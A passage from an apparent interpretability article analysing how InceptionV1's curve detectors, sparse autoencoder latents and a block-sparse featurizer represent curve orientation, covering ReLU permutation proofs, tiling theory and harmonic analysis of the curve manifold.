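If this holds for every vector x, then A and B are the same matrix, with exactly one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Bökman and Kahl give a short proof. Let e_k be the vector with a 1 for neuron k and a 0 for every other neuron.

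1. Set x = −e_k. The ReLU turns x into zero, so the right side is zero. The left side is the ReLU of minus the k-th column of A, so that column has no negative entries. The same goes for every column.
2. Set x = e_k. The left side is now the k-th column of A and the right side is the k-th column of B, so A = B.
3. Suppose row i has two positive entries, p in column k and q in column m. Set x = p·e_m − q·e_k. Entry i of Ax is pq − qp = 0. But ReLU(x) = p·e_m, so entry i on the right side is pq, which is positive. This is a contradiction, so no row has two positive entries.
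4. An invertible matrix has no row or column of zeros, so each row has exactly one positive entry, and each of these is in a different column.

Such a matrix passes each neuron's activity to a single neuron, possibly rescaled. The compact code cannot meet this condition because its matrix for a 36-degree turn has the rows (0.81, −0.59) and (0.59, 0.81). Each row has two non-zero entries, and one of the four entries is negative.

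Ten 36-degree rotations return an image to its original orientation, so they must also restore the neurons' activity. If ten neurons pass activity around a cycle, their ten scale factors must therefore multiply to 1. Rescaling the neurons can then remove the factors, since doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. After rescaling, each rotation only permutes the neurons' activities. Ideal curve detectors would form a cycle of ten. Line detectors would form cycles of five, because a line looks the same after half a turn, and a circle detector's activity would stay the same.

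In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues worked out, for several activation functions, which matrices applied before the function can be replaced by matrices applied after it.

| Function applied to each neuron | Matrices that pass through it |
|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling |
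| leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them | the same as for ReLU |
| sigmoid, which squeezes values between 0 and 1 | permutations only |
| a power x^d | permutations with any non-zero rescaling |

The restriction therefore applies to other nonlinear functions besides the ReLU. Bökman and Kahl report that Wood and Shawe-Taylor derived in 1996, in great generality, which nonlinear functions are compatible with which finite groups of transformations.

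Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied one layer's pre-activations by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled channels than when it mixed them. Later layers can undo a reordering, but after a ReLU acts on mixed channels, no matrix can always restore the original outputs. The experiment shows that a trained network depends on its individual neurons, but it does not show that training must produce rotated copies.

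They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. Reordering and rescaling the channels at the join lowered accuracy by less than 10% at all but one layer, and a full linear map barely lowered it. Rotated families could account for some of this difference, because the preferred orientations of high-low frequency detectors vary between networks, and a linear map can interpolate between two neighbouring neurons while a reordering cannot.

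### Limits of the permutation argument

The argument fails if it has to cover every angle. As an image turns smoothly, the matrix has to change smoothly from the identity, but there is no smooth path from one permutation to another. Rescaling does not help, because repeated turns would make a neuron's activity grow or shrink without limit. Every neuron's activity would have to stay the same as the image turned, so a layer that was exactly equivariant to all rotations in this way could not contain curve detectors or any other neurons that prefer an orientation.

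Rotating a curve therefore permutes the activations of a finite family only when the angle is a multiple of the spacing between its units. In the ten-unit model of coarse coding, the units are 36 degrees apart. A curve at 0 degrees excites three of them and a curve at 18 degrees excites only two, so the second pattern can't be a reordering of the first. On a square grid of pixels, only quarter turns can be exact. These would produce curve detectors in sets of four, so the algebra does not explain why InceptionV1 has ten.

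The proof also requires the equation to hold for every vector x, but real activations occupy only part of the space. If all the pre-activations were always positive there, the ReLU would change nothing and any matrix would satisfy the equation. This is unlikely for the curve family, given the low activity of 3b:379.

A network can also have a symmetry that some of its layers lack. Bökman and Kahl describe a task in which each image contains a shape and its mirror image. A network that detects the shape facing only one way would still classify these images correctly. Similarly, the rim of a plate contains curves at every angle, so one curve detector might be enough to recognise a plate. Copies also require more neurons. A single ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x) matches |x| only when x is not negative, and the only one-neuron network that treats x and −x alike and has equivariant layers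 always outputs zero. Two neurons with opposite signs, paired like the Gabor filters of the first layer, compute |x| exactly.

Olah's team noted in its article on equivariance that a network could be equivariant without transformed copies of its neurons. For a ReLU layer, the proof rules out the most obvious alternative, a linear code that the ReLU preserves, but not more complicated ones.

### Looking for permutations in trained networks

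Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on mirror-symmetric image data come close to having mirrored structure in every layer. They build on an earlier conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that reordering the channels can usually align two networks trained on the same data so well that averaging their weights does little harm. A twin network that starts with mirrored filters and trains on mirrored images ends up as an exact mirror image of the original, and training was just as likely to produce it. If the earlier conjecture is right, reordering channels should align the two, so the original must contain approximate mirrored copies of its own filters.

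The same reasoning applies to quarter turns only if rotated images are as likely as upright ones, which is not true of ImageNet. This reasoning therefore cannot explain the curve detectors by itself.

For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, averaging a network with its mirror image reduced accuracy by 4.0%, not much less than the 5.1% drop from averaging two separately trained networks. Much of the match between a network and its mirror image could therefore come from a general resemblance between trained networks, so the small drop is weaker evidence for mirrored copies than it appears. The difference was much clearer when training added a penalty for treating mirrored images differently, with a drop of 0.2% for a network and its mirror image and 3.7% for two separately trained networks.

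One result from the ResNet50 experiments supports the algebra more directly. Layers that skip every second position cannot treat left and right exactly alike if the image has an even width. With the same penalty, changing the width from 224 to 225 pixels reduced the barrier from 0.54% to about 0.007%, so the reordering was almost exact when the network could be almost symmetric. However, the test considers only reorderings, so a compact code would appear only as a poor match.

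Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained two small autoencoders to compress and rebuild 64×64 images, each containing four simple shapes. They then looked for a single matrix M, not necessarily a permutation, that would turn the 256 middle-layer activations for an image into those for the same image after a quarter turn, with M², M³ and M⁴ covering further turns. M explained 98.7% of the variance. A baseline that assumed rotation leaves the activations unchanged explained 5% in the convolutional autoencoder and 49% in the fully connected one.

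Erdogan and Lucic do not report whether M resembles a permutation, and a good fit does not imply that it does. They took the activations before the ReLU, where any invertible matrix could describe the change. The proof restricts M only if a second matrix also describes the change after the ReLU. A useful follow-up would fit that second matrix and measure how much of each row's weight falls on its largest entry. This test could be misleading because Erdogan and Lucic began with M equal to the identity, so M may still look like the identity in any of the 256 dimensions that the activations do not use.

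### Non-negative outputs and similarity

Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, reach rotated copies by a different route. They do not assume that a layer is equivariant. They ask which outputs y best preserve the similarities between inputs x, by minimising

Σ (x_t · x_t′ − α − y_t · y_t′)²

over all pairs of inputs t and t′. The dot product measures similarity, and α is a threshold below which the outputs should have nothing in common. If α is zero and outputs can be negative, the best solution projects the inputs onto the directions in which they vary most. For inputs on a circle, this gives the cosine and sine. Non-negative outputs lead to a different solution, because the dot product of two non-negative vectors is never below zero.

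Four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees show the difference. With α = 0, each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with its opposite. The cosine and sine reproduce all of these. A non-negative code can't give opposite inputs a similarity below 0, so its total error is at least 4, since the sum counts each of the two opposite pairs twice. Reaching 4 requires four output vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and so at least four neurons. With exactly four, each input has to activate a neuron of its own. Applying a ReLU to the cosine and sine gives an error of 6.

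For a full ring of inputs, Sengupta and colleagues solved a simplified version of the problem. A neuron with preferred angle φ has the tuning curve

u(θ) = A · max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ)

where A sets the height and ψ is how far the response extends to each side. The ten-unit model of coarse coding uses this curve with ψ = 45°. The equation behind it had already appeared in a 1995 theory of orientation tuning in the visual cortex. Substituting the curve into the condition for an optimum links the width to the threshold:

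α = cos ψ · (ψ − sin ψ cos ψ) / (2(sin ψ − ψ cos ψ))

with ψ in radians. A threshold of 0 gives a neuron a range of 90 degrees to each side, and a threshold of about 0.67 gives 45 degrees, roughly the range of 3b:379.

Sengupta's team also proved that if a symmetry can carry any input to any other, at least one optimal solution consists of copies of a single tuning curve, moved by that symmetry. Real data are less regular, so the team also ran simulations. The neurons still tiled the ring when the team distorted it or sampled it unevenly, but with strong clustering, each neuron came to represent one cluster. When the team used 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles, the neurons tiled its orientation. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) reports the same for 71 images of a shoe turned in steps of 5 degrees. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on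 Similarity Matching* (2026) also reports tiling for unevenly sampled rings, using an algorithm that learns from one input at a time.

InceptionV1 was trained to classify photographs, without an explicit objective to preserve similarities. The theory therefore shows that non-negative outputs can cause tiling, but not that they did so in InceptionV1. It also doesn't fix the number of neurons, which can be as large as the number of inputs. Tiling may still be useful for a classifier, since Sengupta's team argues that outputs of this kind help with further computation, such as linear classification.

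Narrow tuning can also have causes other than non-negativity. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) discusses older models, such as sparse coding and independent component analysis, that produce localised responses by explicitly favouring sparse or independent outputs.

### The same constraint in sparse autoencoders

The latents of most SAEs cannot be negative either. To reconstruct a circle exactly from its centre, an SAE needs at least three latents, or four if it uses the positive and negative directions of the cosine and sine. A sparsity penalty favours adding more. One common penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. For a point at 45 degrees, the activations of the four latents add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while a single latent pointing at 45 degrees needs an activation of only 1. Erdogan and Lucic describe the sparsest solution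 as one latent for every orientation of a feature.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling by SAEs. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch with little overlap, while in dilution, groups of overlapping latents together reconstruct each patch. Curve detectors seem to lie between the two, since two or three neurons respond to a typical curve.

Similar tiling in neurons and SAE latents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the SAE has found the network's own units. Two non-negative codes for the same loop could resemble each other even if their preferred angles were unrelated. Later layers receive only the output of the layer's own ReLU, whereas the SAE's ReLU belongs to a separate model, so the tiling it produces may have no counterpart in the network's computation.

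### A code without a ReLU

A transformer's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, is a good place to look for a compact code. No ReLU acts on its entries as it passes from layer to layer, so the algebra allows any invertible change of basis there. Other parts of a transformer do apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, so the contrast with ReLU neurons holds only for the residual stream.

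*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. The researchers averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve.

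The model uses far fewer dimensions than there are counts, but more than the minimum. The extra dimensions make nearby values easier to tell apart. On a circle, two angles 36 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.81 when represented by their cosine and sine. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ at equal strength lowers this to 0.56. At wider angles, the similarity falls below zero, then climbs back to 0 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rebound, which they call ringing, in the character counts. ReLU outputs cannot produce the negative similarities because their dot products are never negative.

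Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35–55 and 45–65, and compared them to curve detectors. The two are similar, but the ten features come from a sparse dictionary whose encoder applies a form of ReLU, whereas the curve detectors are neurons. Replacing the activity in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count was enough to change where the model broke the line, which is good evidence that the model uses the information in that subspace. This result does not rule out the ten features as a description, and the researchers treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

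Godfrey and colleagues made a similar comparison in image classifiers. They counted the units in a layer that matched a human concept, then rotated the axes of the activation space and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number fell as the axes moved away from the neurons. It stayed the same in a version without the ReLU on its residual outputs, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. We would expect this if the ReLU makes individual neurons special. But the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, so the number had less room to fall.

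## The curve family as read by a sparse autoencoder and by a block-sparse featurizer

In 2024, Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, then recorded how its latents responded to drawn curves. Some latents had almost the same tuning as the known curve neurons. Others peaked at orientations where no neuron in the family responds well, filling several of the gaps the OpenAI team had found. Gorton shows only some of the new curve latents, gives no total, and presents the work as a very early report based on examples.

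The SAE had 768 latents and took only the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch as input. Gorton later trained another SAE on all the branches together. In this second SAE, curve latents were among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but no latent of any kind had more than about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. The curve directions from the first SAE are therefore probably incomplete.

### Shared neurons or a finer cut

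The new latents could be a sign of superposition, with the extra curve features stored in neurons that also do other things. If so, the SAE recovers features that nobody could see by examining one neuron at a time.

Alternatively, the SAE may only be dividing a continuous range of orientations more finely. In the ten-unit model of coarse coding, a curve at 18 degrees is midway between two units and gives each a response of 0.83. A latent that points equally along both units' axes could peak at 18 degrees, where no unit peaks, without adding anything to what the two units already provide.

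Interpolation of this kind works less well in a wide gap, where a latent has to draw on other neurons, such as the double curve detectors. This supports the idea that the signal is shared among neurons. It doesn't show that curves at that angle are a separate feature, because the loop of activations also passes through the gap, along other neurons' axes.

Gorton's most direct evidence for superposition comes from the double curve detector 3b:359. Of the three latents with the largest weights to this neuron, two each detected one of its curves, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation fell for the third latent and rose for the other two.

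Superposition predicts this, but a sparse dictionary fitted to a continuous loop might produce the same result. Two distant stretches of the loop have a large coordinate on the same neuron, and latents that each cover a short stretch would separate them. How cleanly the neuron splits also depends on the penalty, which the researcher chose.

The latents' output weights could help tell the explanations apart. A latent that writes mainly to two neighbouring curve neurons probably reflects a finer division of the curve family, while one that writes mainly to neurons outside the family more likely reflects sharing.

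### How one loop can absorb many latents

Gorton later worked with Eric Michaud and Tom McGrath on *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, which examines why an SAE might keep adding latents to one manifold. They trained SAEs on points from a circle, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Four latents can reconstruct every point, but the total loss kept falling slightly as they added more, and it levelled off only after dozens.

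A simplified calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that n directions of length 1 stand evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that the code rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The average sum of activations is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Spacing | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |

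The sum can't go below 1, so most of the reduction comes early. A ReLU encoder can't compute this ideal code exactly, but training pushes it in the same direction.

Later latents on the circle each reduce the loss only slightly, but the reduction can still be larger than that from a latent for a rare feature. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of activations, and the circle is present in a tenth of all inputs. Going from 8 latents to 24 lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 for each added latent. Adding the first latent for a separate feature of length 1, present in a fraction p of inputs, lowers the loss by 0.9p. Another latent on the circle therefore lowers the loss more than a latent for any such feature that occurs less than about once in 29,000 inputs.

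Michaud, Gorton and McGrath describe this competition with two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number discovered grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

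and manifolds take a growing share of the latents. In one simulation with a slowly improving manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

Their own experiments also give good reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. A likely reason is that a narrowly tuned latent needs a threshold. Consider a latent that computes max(0, s · cos d − 0.71), where s is the input's strength and d is its angle from the latent's preferred angle. The latent responds up to 45 degrees away when s is 1 and up to 69 degrees away when s is 2, but never fires when s is 0.5. Narrow slices therefore work well only if strength hardly varies, and real photographs contain both faint and bold curves.

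The evidence from InceptionV1 is ambiguous. Michaud and his colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on all of mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of the latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. These latents could be fine slices of a manifold, since directions 15 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.97. They could also be duplicates, which the SAE's sparsity penalty does little to discourage. Comparing their tuning curves would distinguish the two, because duplicates should peak at the same angle.

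Other work on scaling also links an SAE's error to the shape of what it reconstructs. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 published SAEs for two language models and trained others on 150 artificial manifolds. On the artificial manifolds, dimension governed how fast error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature governed the error that remained with the largest dictionary. A curved loop in a vision network could plausibly also behave differently from a set of separate directions, although they did not test a vision network.

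### A single block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues make the strongest case against treating either the neurons or the latents as the network's units. They use a block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary whose basic parts are groups of directions, to recover the curve manifold in one piece.

In the version they applied to InceptionV1, each block g has a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the rows of a matrix D_g. For an activation vector x, the featurizer computes the block's coordinates

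z_g = γ · x · D_gᵀ

where γ is a single learned scale. It keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors, sets the others to zero and rebuilds x as the sum of z_g · D_g over the blocks it kept. The length of z_g measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction measures where on the manifold the activation lies.

A block's coordinates don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative. A two-dimensional block represents a point at 45 degrees on a circle as (0.71, 0.71) and the opposite point as (−0.71, −0.71). Both vectors have length 1, and the block is active for both. An ordinary SAE latent can't represent opposite points with opposite signs, because it can't be negative.

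An SAE's sparsity constraint also counts each active latent separately, so representing a two-dimensional position faithfully takes two latents. A tight constraint favors using one latent to approximate a short stretch of the loop and another for the next stretch. A block-sparse featurizer counts the whole block once.

Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 128 known factors, half of them curved, adding four together for each example. A single block explained between 93% and 97% of the variance in the factor it matched. An SAE explained about 53%, even using as many of its best-fitting latents as the factor had dimensions. The test compares the two methods fairly on data made of manifolds, but it can't show that InceptionV1's activations are made of manifolds.

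For InceptionV1, one block of 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, including those where the neurons' coverage had gaps. The featurizer had no labels for which neurons belonged to the curve family, so this result gives some independent support to the Distill team's grouping.

The result is less impressive given the size of the block, however. Ten neurons span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block could contain the entire curve family even if each neuron were a separate unit of computation. At least six dimensions would be left for double curve detectors or other features. On DINOv3, a larger and more recent vision model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, and that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of the activations. They do not report the same comparison for the InceptionV1 block.

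The paper gives training settings that apply to all its models. Training minimises reconstruction error, makes the directions perpendicular again every 20 steps, and uses the strongest unselected blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. For InceptionV1, the paper does not state the layer, the number of blocks or how many could be active at once. The layer matters because curve neurons in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, whereas those in mixed3b do not.

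The layer the block comes from also affects what Fel and colleagues can mean by saying that the curve neurons "read off" the manifold. If the block comes from mixed3b, its coordinates are weighted sums of the activity of mixed3b neurons, including the curve neurons. The curve neurons can't take their input from something computed from their own outputs, so in that case "read off" can only mean that each neuron's activity is one coordinate of a point on the loop.

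Fel and colleagues extend their account of sparsity budgets to the original curve neurons, describing the neurons' tiling too as the expected result of an unsuitable assumption about the data. That explanation works for the latents, but nobody fitted the neurons with a sparse dictionary. The ReLU's restriction to non-negative outputs is a better candidate for the cause of the neurons' tiling.

### The harmonics of a turning curve

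With the whole loop in one block, Fel and colleagues could ask what shape it has. They turned a drawn curve through 1,800 orientations, 0.2 degrees apart, and recorded the block's contribution to the reconstruction at each angle θ. This contribution, m(θ), returns to its starting value after a full turn, so they could write it as a sum of harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω [ p_ω cos(ωθ) + q_ω sin(ωθ) ]

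Here p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors, and harmonic ω's share of the variance is proportional to |p_ω|² + |q_ω|². The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, whereas a perfect circle traced at constant speed would have only the first.

The first harmonic distinguishes every orientation. The second has the same value for curves that face opposite ways, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues compare this to models of the early visual cortex that represent a periodic quantity with a few waves. They also suggest that neurons with a 180-degree period read from the second harmonic. However, Olah and colleagues attributed that period to line and edge detectors, and a line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation regardless of how the network encodes curves.

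One illustration projects the loop onto the plane of each harmonic, where it winds once, twice or three times. These counts follow from the formula, because the harmonic ω part of any periodic response repeats ω times per turn. The informative result is therefore how much of the variance is in each harmonic.

Any periodic curve can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues tested in the appendix whether the featurizer might have created the higher ones. They passed only the first harmonic of the input through the same block. In a second version, they replaced the rest of the input with random noise of equal total variance.

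| Response | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network, before the featurizer | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| block, first harmonic only as input | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| block, first harmonic plus noise as input | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third harmonics are hundreds of times larger in the block's response than in the version with noise, which is convincing evidence that they come from the network. They are even stronger in the network's own response, so if anything the block makes the loop look more circular than it is.

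The test rules out noise and distortion by the featurizer as explanations. But neither baseline contains tuned neurons, so the test leaves open whether an ordinary set of curve detectors would give the same result.

### What ten tuned units would produce

The ten-unit model can supply the missing baseline. Each unit's tuning curve is proportional to max(0, cos d − cos ψ), where d is the distance from its preferred orientation and ψ is 45 degrees. The size of each harmonic in this curve is proportional to

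B_ω = ∫ (cos d − cos ψ) · cos(ωd) dd, taken from −ψ to ψ

For the first four harmonics this gives 0.285, 0.236, 0.167 and 0.094. The squared values for all harmonics sum to 0.176, of which the first four contribute 46%, 32%, 16% and 5%.

If the units' tuning curves all have the same shape, these shares do not depend on the number of units or their preferred orientations, because changing a unit's preferred orientation changes the phase of its harmonics but not their size. The shares would be the same for a single unit, or for units that left large gaps or clustered around vertical and horizontal.

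What does change the shares is the width of the tuning curves.

| Range on each side of the peak, ψ | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30% | 26% | 19% | 13% |
| 45° | 46% | 32% | 16% | 5% |
| 60° | 61% | 30% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 90° | 84% | 15% | 0% | 0.6% |

The shares for the network's raw response are all within 6 percentage points of those in the 45-degree row, and 45 degrees was the approximate range of 3b:379 in photographs. The first harmonic's share is 15 points higher in the block's response than in the raw response, so by this measure the ten-unit model resembles the network more closely than the block does.

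This agreement is weak evidence. The 45-degree limit is approximate, the model gives every unit the same smooth curve, and the raw response may include neurons outside the family. Real curve detectors also respond to drawn curves with sudden jumps. These would add to the higher harmonics, which may be why about 6% of the raw response lies beyond the fourth harmonic, compared with 1.5% in the model.

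A sweep with tighter curves could test whether the harmonics reflect the neurons' tuning widths. If they do, the sweep should move variance towards the first harmonic, because tight curves excite the curve detectors over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones do. There would be no reason to expect this shift if a fixed set of waves, unaffected by curvature, underlay the neurons.

Tuned neurons would therefore produce several harmonics, so finding them does not favour a continuous manifold over a set of detectors. The calculation doesn't count against the manifold either, because the ten-unit model also traces a loop.

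### Two descriptions of the same activations

The two readings are compatible because they describe the same activations with different axes. We can draw the loop from the ten tuning curves, and recover the tuning curves from the loop and the neurons' axes.

The loop also lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional space. The first three harmonics, which span two dimensions each, account for 93% of the variance in the ten-unit model. A researcher who analysed the activations without looking at the neurons would find a low-dimensional curve, even though the model consists of ten separate detectors.

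Rotating the axes changes the tuning curves but not the loop. After a suitable rotation, one coordinate of the model follows cos θ, another sin θ, and others cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on, none of which has a single narrow peak. The rotation preserves the distances between points and the share of variance in each harmonic, so the shares can't be used to tell whether the axes are tuned neurons or waves.

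The dictionaries have a similar limitation. Rotating a layer's activations and the dictionary's directions together doesn't change the loss of an SAE or a block-sparse featurizer, so neither objective contains information about which axes are the network's neurons. When an SAE latent lines up with a curve neuron, as some of Gorton's did, the alignment comes from the distribution of the activations.

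The division into neurons matters to the network's computation because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Calling the neurons "fractured views" is still reasonable, in that one neuron's activation gives little information about a curve's angle.

Fel and colleagues do not test the curve block by intervening on it. They describe everything before their experiments on the image generator SDXL as purely statistical. In those experiments, they changed a block's coordinates and the generated pictures changed too. A comparable test in InceptionV1 would shift the block's contribution to a different orientation and check whether the later circle and spiral detectors respond as if the curve had turned. If they did, that would show that later layers use information in the block. Those layers could still depend on the individual neurons, since changing the block's contribution also changes the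 neurons' activity.

### What depends on the dictionary

Some findings about the curve family would change if a researcher retrained the dictionary, and others do not involve a dictionary at all.

| Finding | What can change it |
|---|---|
| number of curve latents | dictionary size and sparsity |
| width of each latent's tuning | sparsity penalty and type of SAE |
| whether one block covers every orientation | block size and number of active blocks |
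| harmonic shares in the block | the featurizer and the drawn curves |
| harmonic shares in the network's response | the drawn curves and the choice of neurons |
| tuning curves of the neurons and their gaps | the drawn curves or photographs |
| weights into and out of the curve neurons | nothing, once the network is trained |

Bhalla and colleagues give examples of how much the first two can vary. They trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and compared their latents for continuous or cyclic concepts. For days of the week, one type divided the space by angle and another along straight boundaries. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. SAEs generally needed more latents to reconstruct a manifold well than the manifold had dimensions.

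The neurons' measured tuning also depends on the experimenter's choices of which curves to draw and which neurons to count as part of the family. These choices don't affect the neurons' weights, which roughly rotate with their preferred orientations.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that SAEs trained from different starting points can divide the same manifold in different but equally valid ways. For InceptionV1, training several SAEs and comparing them would be a fairly easy way to test the latents that fill the gaps. If these latents peak at the same orientations in every run, something in the network's activations must fix those positions. If their peaks shift between runs while the latents that match curve neurons stay in place, the gap-filling latents are probably an arbitrary division of a continuous range. The test would need photographs with an even mix of orientations, because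 latents could also peak consistently at whichever angles are most common.
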